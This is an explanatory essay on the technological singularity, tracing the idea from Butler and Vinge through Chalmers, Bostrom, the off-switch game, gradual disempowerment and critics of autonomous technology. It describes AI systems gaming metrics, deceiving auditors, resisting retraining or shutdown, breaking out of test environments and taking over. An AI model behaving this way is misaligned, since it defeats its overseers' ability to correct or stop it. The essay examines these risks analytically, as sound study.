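# The technological singularity and the fear of losing control to machines smarter than humans

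## What the singularity means and where the idea came from

The technological singularity is a hypothetical point at which technological change, usually through machine intelligence, outruns people's ability to predict and control it. In the best-known version, engineers build a machine that is better than they are at building machines. That machine designs a better one, its successor does the same, and soon the most capable minds on Earth are machines. Writers disagree about what would happen to people after that. Some expect humans to go extinct, or to live among machines as animals now live among us. Others expect an end to disease and drudgery. Many researchers expect neither, because they doubt the process would ever start.

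The word comes from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or a theory no longer applies. Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction novelist, applied it to machine intelligence in a short piece for the magazine *Omni* in January 1983, the earliest use listed in the Historical Dictionary of Science Fiction's entry *Singularity*. He wrote that people would soon create intelligences greater than their own, and that history would then reach a transition "as impenetrable as the knotted space-time at the center of a black hole". He was worried partly as a novelist, because he thought a believable story set more than a century ahead now needed a nuclear war in between to hold technology back enough for the world to stay intelligible.

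### Three claims under one name

Writers have since used the word for several different claims, so two people arguing about "the singularity" often mean different things by it. Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has spent most of his career on the dangers of machine intelligence, tried to separate these claims in a 2007 essay for the blog of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research group he founded. He counted three schools of thought and gave each a modest core claim and a much bolder strong claim.

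The core claim of the accelerating-change school is that new technology speeds up the development of more technology, so the recent past is a poor guide to how much change lies ahead. The strong claim adds that this change follows smooth curves, typically exponential ones, so one can predict fairly precisely when a given technology will arrive. Yudkowsky placed the inventor and forecaster Ray Kurzweil in this school.

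Vinge belongs to the event horizon school of thought. In this view, human brains have produced all technology so far, and once something smarter takes over, the future will differ in kind from anything people have known. In the strong form of this view, nobody can say anything about that future, because predicting what a superhuman mind would do requires being at least as smart. For example, to predict where the chess computer Deep Blue will move, you would have to play chess at its level.

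The third school expects an intelligence explosion, an idea that the British statistician I. J. Good set out in 1965. Intelligence produces technology, so a technology that raises intelligence creates a feedback loop. The school's strong claim is that each improvement triggers, on average, more than one further improvement of similar size, as in a nuclear chain reaction. If each improvement led to an average of half a further improvement, the whole chain would add up to two improvements, counting the first. At an average of nine tenths, it would add up to ten. At one or above, the sum has no limit, and the process continues until it reaches physical limits.

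This third school uses three related terms. *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) treats the singularity as the hypothesised end state, the intelligence explosion as the process that would lead there, and recursive self-improvement as the mechanism driving that process. Recursive self-improvement means that AI systems help to build better AI systems, which then help to build still better ones, with or without people involved. An AI company could have recursive self-improvement without an intelligence explosion if each round brought less improvement than the one before.

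Evidence for one of the three claims does little to support the other two. The price of computing fell along a fairly steady curve for decades, which supports accelerating change. But human engineers kept the curve going, so it isn't evidence of what happens when machines do the engineering. It doesn't support the event-horizon claim either, since a steady curve is easy to predict. If an AI company showed that its systems did most of the work of building their successors, that would bear directly on the intelligence explosion, but it would leave open whether medicine, housing or transport is changing any faster than it did in 1950. And a machine somewhat cleverer than the cleverest human might act in ways that nobody could foresee, even if it never improved itself.

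Yudkowsky wrote that the three core claims support each other, while the three strong claims tend to contradict each other. For example, someone might predict what 2099 will be like by extending Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, past the arrival of superhuman AI. The strong event-horizon claim rules out such a prediction. The prediction also assumes that progress will keep to its old pace after minds running at the speed of transistors have taken over the work, which the strong explosion claim denies.

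The strong event-horizon claim seems the weakest of the three. Someone who cannot guess any of Deep Blue's moves can still predict with some confidence that it will beat them at chess. Most arguments about the danger of superhuman machines rely on rough predictions like this one, about outcomes rather than individual moves. If the future beyond the horizon were unknowable, nobody would have grounds to fear it or look forward to it.

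Leaders of the AI industry also mix different meanings of the singularity. The mathematician Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, quotes Elon Musk as saying in February 2025 that "we are on the event horizon of the singularity", and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, as saying four months later that we are past it and that "the takeoff has started". Klainerman takes the event horizon to mean a point of no return, after which AI systems improve themselves without help. On that reading, Musk and Altman are describing an intelligence explosion with a metaphor that Vinge chose for the limits of foresight.

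### From Butler to Vinge

The fear of losing control to machines is older than the computer. On 13 June 1863, less than four years after Charles Darwin published *On the Origin of Species*, a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand, printed Samuel Butler's letter *Darwin Among the Machines* under the pen name Cellarius. Butler treated the lever, the wedge and the pulley as the primordial forms of mechanical life, and asked where its evolution was heading. He thought machines would become the masters and people their servants, and he called for "war to the death" against them, a line that may be partly ironic, according to the philosophy website Integral World. In his novel *Erewhon* (1872), he described a country that had fought such a war and smashed most of its machines. Butler's machines evolve because people keep breeding better ones, and he makes little of the idea that machines might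 design each other.

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, which opened in Prague in 1921, introduced the word "robot", from the Czech for forced labour. Čapek's robots are artificial flesh and blood, made in a factory so that people need not work. They revolt and kill everyone except one man, whom they spare because he works with his hands as they do. When they discover that the formula for making robots has burned, they beg him to find it again. The play depicts a revolt but not a loop of self-improvement, since the robots can't even copy themselves, let alone make a better version.

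Alan Turing, who had worked out the theory of the general-purpose computer in the 1930s, applied the question to machines that existed. In *Can Digital Computers Think?*, a talk that the BBC broadcast on 15 May 1951, he discussed Ada Lovelace's remark, made more than a hundred years earlier, that Charles Babbage's planned calculating engine could do whatever people knew how to order it to do, but had no pretension to originate anything. Turing agreed that a computer follows its orders, but denied that whoever gives the orders must know what will result. Even if people could keep thinking machines in their place, for instance by turning off the power at strategic moments, he thought that the species would feel "greatly humbled". He predicted that the danger, if it came at all, would almost certainly come within the next thousand years.

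In a second radio talk of the period, *Intelligent Machinery, A Heretical Theory*, Turing (1951) described how one might raise such a machine. He proposed to start with a fairly simple one and give it a record of its own moves and how they turned out. A schoolmaster who knew nothing of its inner workings would then train it with two keys, one for pleasure and one for pain. Turing expected that once this method had started to work, the machine would soon outstrip "our feeble powers". The machines would not die, and they could sharpen their wits on one another, so he concluded that we should expect them to take control at some stage, as in *Erewhon*. He spent one sentence on this conclusion and gave hardly any argument for it. He did not explain why greater intelligence should lead to control and not merely to better advice, and much of the later literature is an attempt to explain this.

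The name "singularity" goes back to John von Neumann, another founder of computing. After his death in 1957, his friend Stanislaw Ulam published a memorial article recalling a conversation between them about ever-accelerating technology, which seemed to be heading for "some essential singularity" in human history, after which life could not go on in its familiar form. Vinge (1993) quotes the passage in *The Coming Technological Singularity* but notes that von Neumann appears to have been thinking of ordinary progress, not superhuman intellect, a point that later retellings tend to omit. In Yudkowsky's terms, von Neumann was describing accelerating change that leads to a horizon.

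Elsewhere von Neumann came much closer to the idea of an intelligence explosion. In work on self-reproducing automata that he began in the late 1940s, he asked why machines seem able to make only things simpler than themselves, while living creatures have evolved into more complicated ones. He answered, in a passage that Zhang and colleagues quote, that there is a critical size. Below it, each automaton builds something less complex than itself and the line degenerates, but above it the process, "if properly arranged, can become explosive", with each automaton producing others of higher potential than its own. He acknowledged that he had no precise definition of complexity.

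The first serious argument in print between two people who knew the machines appeared in *Science* in 1960. Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of control and feedback in animals and machines), had been following a program by Arthur Samuel of IBM that could learn to play checkers better than Samuel himself. Wiener took this as evidence that machines can go beyond the limits of their designers. He also warned that they work so fast that the damage may be complete by the time anyone notices something has gone wrong. He concluded that if we can't step in once a machine is running, we had better be sure that the purpose we gave it is the one we really want.

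Samuel published a reply a few months later, with the word "refutation" in its title. He argued that a machine has no will, that nothing comes out of it that people have not put in, apart from occasional malfunctions, and that whoever set its goals is to blame if it does harm. He may well have been right about will, but Wiener's argument doesn't depend on it, because a machine with no wishes can still pursue a badly chosen goal too quickly for anyone to stop it. Samuel's claim about what comes out of a machine repeats Lovelace's remark, which Turing had already answered with his seed. Samuel's own program also counts against the claim, since he gave it the rules of checkers and a method of learning, and it developed a skill he did not have himself. His point about responsibility has lasted better, and people who think the fear of machines distracts from the companies that build them still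 make it.

Vinge's 1993 essay, written for a NASA-sponsored symposium, brought these ideas together and added a predicted date range. He saw four routes to superhuman intelligence: computers that "wake up", large networks that do so together with their users, links between people and computers so close that the pair counts as superhuman, and biological improvement of the human brain. Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. He gave the range because a critic had complained that AI enthusiasts were always promising results in thirty years. In the abstract, he predicted more boldly that the means to create it would exist within thirty years, but by the end of 2023 no machine surpassed people in every area. The wider range ends in 2030, about four years from now.

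Vinge based the date of his forecast largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware, which is the idea of accelerating change. His mechanism, in which superhuman minds create still more intelligent ones on ever shorter timescales, is Good's intelligence explosion. The name and the mood come from the idea of a horizon beyond which the future can't be predicted. The essay that made the singularity famous therefore already combined the ideas whose confusion annoyed Yudkowsky. A reader can accept the hardware trend without accepting that an intelligence explosion will follow. Vinge himself considered smarter minds essential to the singularity. Without them, he thought, people would get a glut of technical riches that they never properly absorbed.

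### The basic terms, and how AI systems are made

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is an AI system that can do most intellectual work about as well as people can. AlphaZero taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi and plays them far better than any human, but it is not AGI because it can only play board games. A system that could keep a company's accounts and then, after the kind of introduction a new employee gets, draft its contracts would be a good candidate. People disagree widely about how capable a system must be to count as AGI, so claims that it has arrived or is decades away mean little unless we know which standard the speaker is using.

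Superintelligence goes further and means an intellect that far exceeds the best human minds in nearly every field. It would out-think the leading physicist about physics and the most experienced diplomat about a treaty. Vinge distinguished a weak form, which is a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong form that is better in kind. He suggested that a dog's mind running at enormous speed might live through a thousand years of a dog's experience without reaching a single human insight. He complained that most speculation imagines only the weak form.

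Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. If a programmer asks a system to make failing software tests pass and it deletes the tests, it has satisfied the literal request without helping the programmer. Wiener's warning about purposes was about alignment, though the word was not yet used that way.

Loss of control is a state in which people can no longer correct, stop or replace the AI systems that shape events. Imagine that AI systems run a country's electricity grid and its operators notice them making bad decisions. If the operators can switch to another system, they still have control and can repair the fault. They have lost control if the AI systems block every attempt to change them, but also if nobody remembers how to run the grid without them, so loss of control doesn't require a machine that resists. Alignment and control can each compensate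 for a failure of the other. People can fix a badly aligned system if they can still switch it off, so the usual form of the fear requires both to fail together.

The way current AI systems are trained helps explain why alignment is hard. A language model, the kind of system behind today's chatbots, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers, often hundreds of billions of them, which start out random. A training program shows the model a stretch of text, has it guess the next token (a word or piece of a word), and shifts the numbers slightly to make the right answer more likely. It does this over trillions of tokens. In later rounds, the model attempts tasks such as answering a question or repairing code, a human rater or an automatic test scores each attempt, and the program adjusts the numbers to make high-scoring behaviour more common. People supply these objectives, as Klainerman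 stresses, and they also choose the text and write the training program. But nobody writes a line of code that settles how the model will respond to a particular request, and researchers can so far read only fragments of what the numbers encode. This arrangement is fairly close to Turing's schoolmaster with his two keys. When such a system does something unwanted, there is usually no faulty line to correct, so developers mostly train it further and test whether the behaviour has gone away.

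### Four positions

People take four positions on the singularity. The first is that machines that improve themselves would escape human control and might kill everyone. The second, which owes more to philosophers of technology than to computer scientists, is that people can lose control even of machines that aren't intelligent, because technology develops by its own logic and shapes human goals more than people steer it. The third is that machines that surpass humans would be welcome, as liberators or as heirs. The fourth is that no singularity is coming.

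People who hold these views differ in temperament and values, but they also disagree about questions that evidence can help answer. One is whether self-improvement compounds or gets harder with each round until it fades. Those who fear the explosion and many of those who welcome it hold views that depend on it compounding, while the sceptics mostly expect it to fade. People also disagree about whether self-improvement has already begun in the companies that now use AI systems to build AI systems, and whether capable systems already slip out of their operators' control in small ways that might grow. Another question is whether people ever brought an earlier dangerous technology, such as nuclear weapons, under control once they knew how to build it. If they did, the view that technology always escapes control is too strong as it stands. Otherwise, people who want to slow AI down are asking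 for something without precedent.

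## The case that self-improving machines would escape human control

The argument for fearing a singularity has two stages. In the first, machines about as capable as people lead to far more capable ones. In the second, people lose control of those more capable machines. Someone can accept one stage and reject the other, so it helps to set out the premises separately.

The first stage:

1. People will build AI systems that match humans at most intellectual work, including AI research.
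2. Soon afterwards there will be systems that surpass the best humans.
3. Those systems will design better ones, which will do the same, until AI is far beyond the human level.

The second stage:

4. A highly intelligent system can have almost any goal.
5. Today's training methods do not reliably produce the goals that developers intend.
6. Whatever its goal, a system will usually achieve more of it by staying in operation and gaining resources.
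7. Once a system far surpasses people, they can no longer correct a mistake in its goals.

Anyone who accepts all seven should expect developers who build superintelligence with today's methods to lose control of it, probably permanently. The argument does not require the machines to hate anyone or be conscious. People who would welcome machines that surpass us can accept the whole list and dispute only whether the outcome would be bad.

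### From human-level machines to far greater ones

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good 1966, usually dated 1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine could design better ones, and "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". It would be "the last invention that man need ever make", provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Many quotations omit this condition, which appears in the fuller passage on the reading site Bookmate.

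Good was hopeful, and his paper opens by claiming that human survival depends on building such a machine early. He also thought it more likely than not that someone would build one in the twentieth century. Boys Who Cried AI, a website that records failed predictions, now lists that forecast as wrong. Good mentioned control in only one clause of his famous sentence, which later writers developed into most of the argument's second stage.

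The philosopher David Chalmers tried to give an argument for what Good had said would "unquestionably" happen. In *The Singularity*, Chalmers (2010) used AI for machines at the human level, AI+ for machines above it and AI++ for machines far above it. His equivalence premise is that there will be AI before long. His extension premise is that if there is AI, AI+ will follow soon after, and his amplification premise is that if there is AI+, AI++ will follow soon after. These correspond to the first three premises in the list above. By "before long" he meant within centuries, and by "soon after" he meant within decades or years. Prinz (2013), in a commentary on the paper, took this to mean that nobody now alive would see AI++ unless medicine found a way to extend life dramatically. Because the first premise allows centuries, a missed date like Good's is only weak evidence against it.

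Chalmers qualified every premise and the conclusion with the words "absent defeaters." A defeater is anything that keeps intelligent systems from using their capacity to design other intelligent systems. Prinz mentions natural disasters and a lack of motivation, and a treaty that stopped AI research would count too. Because Chalmers described only what happens if nothing gets in the way, people who want to slow AI down can agree with him entirely while hoping to create a defeater themselves. Whether people have ever restrained an earlier dangerous technology bears on their chances of success but doesn't affect the premises.

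Some of the three premises are better supported than others. For equivalence, Chalmers could point out that evolution produced human intelligence without understanding it, and that the brain is a physical system that a computer could in principle simulate. Extension depends on how people reach human-level AI. If they do it by training larger models on more data, they can probably improve the AI further the same way, but it wouldn't be obvious how to improve a software copy of a human brain.

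Amplification, the third premise, is the hardest to defend. Chalmers supported it by assuming that a gain in intelligence brings at least a proportionate gain in the ability to design intelligent systems. If each system can design a successor 10% more capable than itself, then after fifty generations the latest system is about 117 times as capable as the first. If the gain instead halves each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5% and so on, the latest system is only about 21% more capable than the first, and no later one will be noticeably better. Both series begin with the same 10% gain, so we can't tell from a first round of self-improvement which one we are in. The philosopher David Thorstad directs his main objections at this premise.

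Massimo Pigliucci, another philosopher, raised a more basic objection to the talk in which Chalmers presented the argument. In a piece for IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, he complained that Chalmers refused to define AI, AI+ or AI++. The complaint is fair, but the argument can survive without a general measure of intelligence. It requires only that the ability to design AI systems keeps growing and that the other abilities people worry about grow with it. The second condition could fail if a system became superb at designing AI systems but stayed mediocre at persuading people or running a factory. The first stage would then succeed without leading to the second.

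Nick Bostrom, a philosopher who then worked at Oxford, put the crux of the first stage into a formula in *Superintelligence* (2014):

rate of improvement = optimisation power ÷ recalcitrance

Optimisation power is the amount of skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance is the effort that a given improvement requires. If a company doubles its research effort while improvements become twice as hard to find, progress continues at the old rate. At first, people supply nearly all the effort. Bostrom expected a crossover, after which the system supplies most of it, so that each improvement adds to the effort behind the next. An explosion will follow if effort then grows faster than recalcitrance. The formula can't be used to predict whether this will happen, because neither quantity has an agreed unit, so researchers have had to turn to growth equations with quantities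 they can estimate.

The second premise, that AI won't stop at the human level, has better evidence. *The Problem* (2024), a statement by Yudkowsky's Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), cites the board game Go. Within a year, Go programs went from never winning a match against the worst human professionals to never losing one against the best. AlphaGo Zero surpassed every human player after three days of learning without any human games. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire. Evolution could not enlarge the human brain much further because a bigger head needs a wider birth canal, which makes walking harder, but engineers can often give a machine ten times the computing power by connecting ten times as many chips.

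Go makes the case look somewhat stronger than it is. Its rules are exact, and a program can play itself millions of times and learn immediately who won. A system being trained in diplomacy would have to wait months to find out whether a treaty held. Still, it would be surprising if human abilities were the limit of what is possible, and few sceptics claim that they are. Sceptics mostly doubt that machines will reach human ability soon, or that they will improve faster once they do.

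### From greater intelligence to loss of control

Suppose a national health service trains an AI system to cut hospital waiting times and scores it on the average wait in its database. At first the system works as hoped, finding idle operating theatres and rearranging surgeons' schedules. Later it finds that deleting patients from the list removes their waits from the average, and that sending family doctors a discouraging letter reduces referrals.

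In this debate, intelligence means skill at finding the means to an end. Bostrom argued in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012) that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, which he called the orthogonality thesis (premise 4). A machine's skill at scheduling would therefore not stop it from pursuing a harmful goal. A chess program, for example, searches for moves that raise a score. If a programmer reverses the sign of the score, the same search will find losing moves just as well.

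Some philosophers would resist the orthogonality thesis, the claim that a brilliant system could have a bad goal. Chalmers contrasts David Hume, who thought that reason serves our desires and doesn't choose them, with Immanuel Kant, who tied morality to rationality. If Kant was right, an explosion of intelligence might bring better morals, though the record of very clever people gives that hope little support. But the thesis is only that such a system is possible, and it doesn't establish how likely one is.

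How likely this is depends on premise 5, about training. The health service wanted shorter waits, but its training program strengthened whatever behaviour lowered the recorded number, and for a long time the same behaviour may have done both. Paul Christiano, who helped invent the method of training chatbots on human ratings, thinks developers already have this problem. According to *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), current methods produce models that pursue high scores and increasingly cheat, lie and even manipulate people to get them. When developers penalise cheating, the models sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

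Today's chatbots also provide evidence against premise 5. They were trained on an enormous amount of writing about what people want, and they usually interpret a vague request the way the person meant it. A hospital system built on such a model would have enough information to recognise that nobody wanted it to delete patients. That doesn't guarantee that it would leave them alone, but it makes the premise less obvious than it looked in 2014, when the typical worry was a machine that took its orders too literally. AI researchers probably disagree about this premise more than any other, and the incidents of 2026, in which AI agents broke out of test environments, are directly relevant to it.

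If the administrators noticed the missing patients and decided to retrain the system, the retraining would raise the recorded waits and so work against the system's present goal. Preventing it would therefore serve that goal, as would gaining more computing power, wider access to the records and a say in the budget. Steve Omohundro argued in *The Basic AI Drives* (2008) that subgoals of this kind are useful for nearly any final goal, and Bostrom later called them convergent. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of the field's standard textbook, gives the example of a robot told to fetch coffee, which has a reason to stop anyone from switching it off because it couldn't then fetch the coffee.

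A simple example shows why premise 6 covers most goals. Suppose a system can bring about any of nine outcomes if it stays on, and switching it off leads to a tenth. If its goal ranks the ten outcomes at random, being switched off comes first only one time in ten. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved much more general results of this kind in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power* (2021). Their theorems concern systems that choose perfectly. Training doesn't produce perfect choosers or assign goals at random, so the theorems make the premise more plausible but don't establish it for any existing system.

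Russell himself has proposed a way around premise 6. In *The Off-Switch Game* (2016), he and three colleagues considered a machine that aims to satisfy human preferences but is unsure what they are. Suppose it estimates that its plan has a 75% chance of being worth 10 to people and a 25% chance of being worth −10. If it goes ahead without asking, the plan is worth 5 on average. If it lets people switch it off, they will stop the plan in the bad case and allow it in the good one, which is worth 7.5 on average, so the machine has a reason to leave the switch alone. That reason weakens as the machine becomes more certain about what people want, and disappears if it becomes completely certain, whether or not it is right. It also depends on people recognizing bad plans, and it is unclear how to train a language model to have this kind of uncertainty.

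As long as the hospital system is weaker than its administrators, they can defeat it by restoring the records from a backup and turning it off. A system far more capable than they are could foresee the audit, keep the files that auditors read in perfect order and show no resistance until it was sure to succeed. By then, it might have copies running elsewhere. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares stress that developers have to test a system while it is still too weak to escape, but need the results to hold once it is strong enough. They compare this to launching a space probe, which nobody can repair once it has left, and engineers have lost many probes.

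People usually learn to handle a dangerous technology by trial and error, over decades. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* warns that an intelligence explosion would by default leave no time for that. The first stage matters most to the second here, because if capabilities grew slowly, people would meet the deceptive hospital system in a weak and clumsy form and have years to study it before they faced a strong one.

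Some researchers think people could still supervise such systems with help. *Being Against Handoverism*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, describes a proposal by Boaz Barak to have AI systems monitor other AI systems, and to keep the aligned ones far enough ahead that a misaligned one could never endanger the world. This is an objection to premise 7, since people would no longer have to outwit the strongest system on their own. But they would have to trust the monitors, which would require training methods that reliably produce the goals people intend.

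### Losing control without a fight

People could also lose control without any system resisting them. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and five colleagues, argues that economies, governments and cultures have served people tolerably well partly because they couldn't run without them. Employers needed workers, and rulers needed taxpayers and soldiers. Votes and purchases give people some influence, but much of their bargaining power comes from being able to stop working. If AI systems do the work better and more cheaply, people lose that power, even if every election law stays in force. Oil states are a partial precedent, because a government that lives on oil revenue can ignore its citizens more easily than one that lives on their taxes.

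In this version, the hospital system never deletes a patient, but it schedules operations so well that the health service lets it decide whom to treat first, and later which treatments to fund. Ministers can still overrule it, but waiting times get worse whenever they do. After some years, nobody at the ministry understands the system's decisions well enough to dispute them, and the minister who signs the budget can no longer realistically refuse.

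Russell is especially concerned that people could lose the knowledge civilisation needs to keep going. In *Human Compatible* (2019) he estimates that people have spent about a trillion person-years teaching and learning it. If machines do the work, young people lose much of their reason to spend twenty years learning how to do it, and the knowledge could be lost if a single generation doesn't learn it.

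Competition makes it hard for firms to avoid handing decisions to machines. A firm whose managers check every decision will be slower than a rival whose managers check none. In a comment that thezvi reprints, an OpenAI employee who posts as roon wrote that organisations, whatever their original goal, end up bringing about the machine future faster and "giving more of oneself to it".

*Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) recounts a conversation with a man who builds AI at a large company. He told Teslo that he didn't prefer permanent rule by a benevolent AI, but saw no alternative once superintelligence existed, and didn't think anyone could stop it from being built. He is one anonymous source, and Teslo had lived in San Francisco for three weeks, but she says the attitude isn't unusual there. Others in the industry reject the idea of such a handover, including Jan Leike, who works on alignment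 at Anthropic.

This slower argument depends on the first premise, that machines will match people at most work. It doesn't require an intelligence explosion, a badly chosen goal or a machine that resists being switched off, so Thorstad's objections don't refute it. Its weak point is the assumption that people would keep handing over decisions after they had seen where this was leading. They might instead pass and enforce laws that reserve certain decisions for humans. Philosophers who think that technology in general escapes human control doubt that they would.

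### Who holds the view, and how strongly

Yudkowsky and Soares hold the strongest version of this view. They are nearly certain that everyone on Earth would die if anyone built superintelligence with anything like present methods. MIRI likewise calls human extinction "the expected outcome" in that case, and would be moderately surprised if AI more capable than any human were still two decades away. They don't believe that anyone has to build it, and they want governments to prevent it.

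Geoffrey Hinton, who won the Nobel Prize in 2024 for his work on neural networks, is less sure. MIRI quotes him as saying that 10% would be a reasonable number to give governments for the chance that AI wipes out humanity within twenty years. In April 2024 he said he thought the risk was above 50%. He has said that the higher figure is his own judgement, and that his lower ones allow for colleagues who see less danger. Common Dreams' *Urgent Calls to Halt AI Race Grow* gives his estimate as 10 to 20% and quotes his recent warning that the US Congress has "maybe a year" left to act. *Geoffrey Hinton and Paul Christiano Converge on Urgent Three-Year Warnings* (Myle, 2026) reports second-hand that he used to think machines more intelligent than people were at least a decade away and no longer does.

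Someone can think every premise of the argument is likely and still arrive at a figure like Hinton's 10 or 20%, because there are seven premises. If each has an 80% chance of being true and all are independent, the chance that all seven are true is about 21%. At 90% each it is 48%, and at 70% it is 8%. The premises aren't really independent, so these numbers aren't reliable estimates, but they show that people who disagree only mildly about each premise can reach very different probabilities for the conclusion.

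Christiano's view has changed quickly. In September 2026 he joined the board and safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that oversees OpenAI. In his *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (2026), he warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control in the very near term". According to Raj's *OpenAI board member says firm not doing enough, warns of catastrophic risks*, Christiano expected that if developers fully automated AI research, six months might bring more progress in algorithms than the nearly ten years since the Transformer, the design behind today's language models. That September he put the chance of a catastrophic loss of control at 4% within one year and 15% within three, according to Infobae's *Un miembro del directorio de OpenAI advirtió de un riesgo alto* (2026), which takes the figures from Gizmodo.

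On 9 November he gave the first of three Hinton Lectures in Toronto and opened with what he called his most important sentence, that "there is a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years". He meant that AI systems pursuing their own goals would decide what happens on Earth, as people do now, and that anyone who tried to stop them would be as ineffective as a lone person trying to stop the US military. He declined to put a number on the three-year risk because there is no model for calculating it and no set of similar cases to compare it with. He thought a takeover would be something like a coin flip if developers built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He hoped for much better odds, but called the risk "exceptionally high" even with realistic policy responses.

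He was a little more specific on Dwarkesh Patel's podcast a week later. He said the risk of a takeover over the next year looks "more like a 10% risk than a 1% risk", and significantly higher if developers proceed at full speed (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*). He gave superintelligence within a year maybe a one in three chance if nobody slows down. The headline of Constantin (2026), *OpenAI board member puts AI takeover risk next year at about 10%*, is firmer than what he said, because he was choosing between two orders of magnitude. He was also speaking for himself, not for OpenAI.

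The change since September seems to have come mostly from premise 3. Christiano said that over two months he had raised his probability of sustained acceleration from one half to about two thirds, based on weak data. He cited the many mathematical results from AI systems in October and an investigation of Anthropic's research by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. METR's report also influenced Eli Lifland, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, who wrote that he was very worried humanity might no longer be in control of its future within three to twelve months. A post by thezvi collecting such reactions includes a complaint from roon that the phrase is confusing, since some people use it as a euphemism for extinction and others for something like gradual disempowerment. The complaint applies to most of the numbers in this debate. Hinton's percentages are for extinction,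 while Christiano's are for takeover, which some or all of humanity might survive.

Alexandr Wang, the chief AI officer of Meta, gave a timescale but no probability. "Superintelligence is arriving," he wrote on 22 November, in a post quoted in TheWrap's *Meta AI Chief Warns Against Handing Over Society to Artificial Superintelligence*. He expected the choices of the next year to matter greatly. He found it hard to imagine people keeping control over unconstrained recursive self-improvement, or over a system a thousand times smarter than they are. He also called it lazy thinking in the industry to believe that superintelligence is inevitable and that the only problem is making it safe. In Chalmers's terms, he was arguing that a defeater is still available. He runs one of the laboratories that would have to supply it, and Free Press Journal's *Humanity Should Not Surrender Control To AI* notes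 that he did not say whether Meta's own approach is part of the "default path" he criticised.

Wang's case for the first stage rests on a mathematical result. Two days before his post, a mathematician at Anthropic had announced that he had found a proof of the 167-year-old Riemann hypothesis with the company's model Claude. Wang reasoned that AI research is far less demanding intellectually, so models will soon automate it too. The comparison leaves out much of what makes research slow. A computer can check a formal proof step by step, but to find out whether a new training method works, someone has to run it, often for weeks on scarce chips. Christiano draws the same parallel between mathematics and machine learning, but BetaKit's *AI development unlikely to slow anytime soon, OpenAI Foundation board member says* (2026) reports that in his second lecture he granted that machine learning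 is "messier" and that a shortage of computing power holds it back more.

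## The case that technology in general escapes human control

A machine doesn't have to be intelligent for people to lose control of it. Henry David Thoreau complained in the 1850s that "we do not ride on the railroad; it rides upon us". He meant that people had begun to arrange their lives around the railway. In the twentieth century several writers turned complaints like his into a theory, the thesis of autonomous technology. If they are right, losing control of superintelligence would be an extreme case of something that has been happening for a long time.

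### Efficiency as the measure of every choice

The most extreme version comes from the French sociologist Jacques Ellul (1954), in *The Technological Society*. He wrote about what he called technique, "the totality of methods, rationally arrived at and having absolute efficiency" in every field of human activity. The International Jacques Ellul Society's *Ellul and Technique* stresses that machines are only one product of technique. A sales script and a system for marking exams are techniques too.

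Ellul thought that technique takes over in stages. People begin with something they value, such as educated children, and look for the best means of getting it. The means improve until they take up most of people's attention. Comparing them requires measurements, which capture only part of what people originally valued. Eventually the measurements determine which method is used, and the person who seems to be choosing has become "a device for recording effects and results".

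In *Autonomous Technology*, the American political theorist Langdon Winner (1977) gives an example from university entrance tests in the United States. Computers marked these tests, so the questions were multiple choice and could not measure how well a student wrote. An official of the testing organisation reported hearing from teachers that schools would stop valuing writing if the tests left it out. Nobody had decided that writing no longer mattered. The imaginary hospital system that deletes patients to shorten recorded waits fails in the same way, except that in the schools people did the optimising.

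Ellul's theory has a serious weakness. A method is efficient only relative to some goal, and people disagree about goals. A car may be efficient in passengers carried per hour but wasteful in fuel. Ellul argued that people who abandon an excellent method must have found it less efficient from another point of view. But if any choice can count as efficient from some point of view, no choice could show that he was wrong. He also granted that technique had not always been dominant. The ancient Greeks, he wrote, deliberately tried to limit its influence because they valued science as wisdom and had little interest in applying it.

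### Drift, and ends that follow the means

Winner made the more modest claim that much technological change is drift, in which people adopt many inventions, each for its own narrow reasons, and nobody chooses the combined result. His best example comes from the anthropologist Pertti Pelto, who studied the Skolt Lapps, reindeer herders in northern Finland. In the 1960s a schoolteacher brought a snowmobile to the area for fishing trips. Herders soon bought their own because the machines let them round up the reindeer in a single operation.

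Once herders began using snowmobiles, they no longer spent the winter close to their reindeer, and the tame animals went wild. The number of reindeer fell, possibly because being chased by snowmobiles strained pregnant females. Families who couldn't afford the machines and their upkeep sold their reindeer and gave up herding. A highly egalitarian society became unequal very quickly. The herders had freely chosen the snowmobile for a sensible reason, but they had not chosen these effects.

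Winner did not think better forecasting would end drift, because people don't entirely want to end it. An invention usually turns out to have uses its makers never imagined, and people count on such surprises when they welcome it. If people had insisted on knowing all the effects of the computer before allowing it, they would never have allowed it.

Winner also described "reverse adaptation", in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they already have. After the Moon landings, for example, NASA had reached its goal but still had thousands of skilled people and a great deal of equipment. It proposed a space shuttle and missions to the planets, and in each case the underlying argument was that the team must not break up. Power companies spent millions advertising appliances that used a lot of electricity while warning of an energy crisis. Winner found similar behaviour in firms that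 control their markets and in industries that dominate their regulators.

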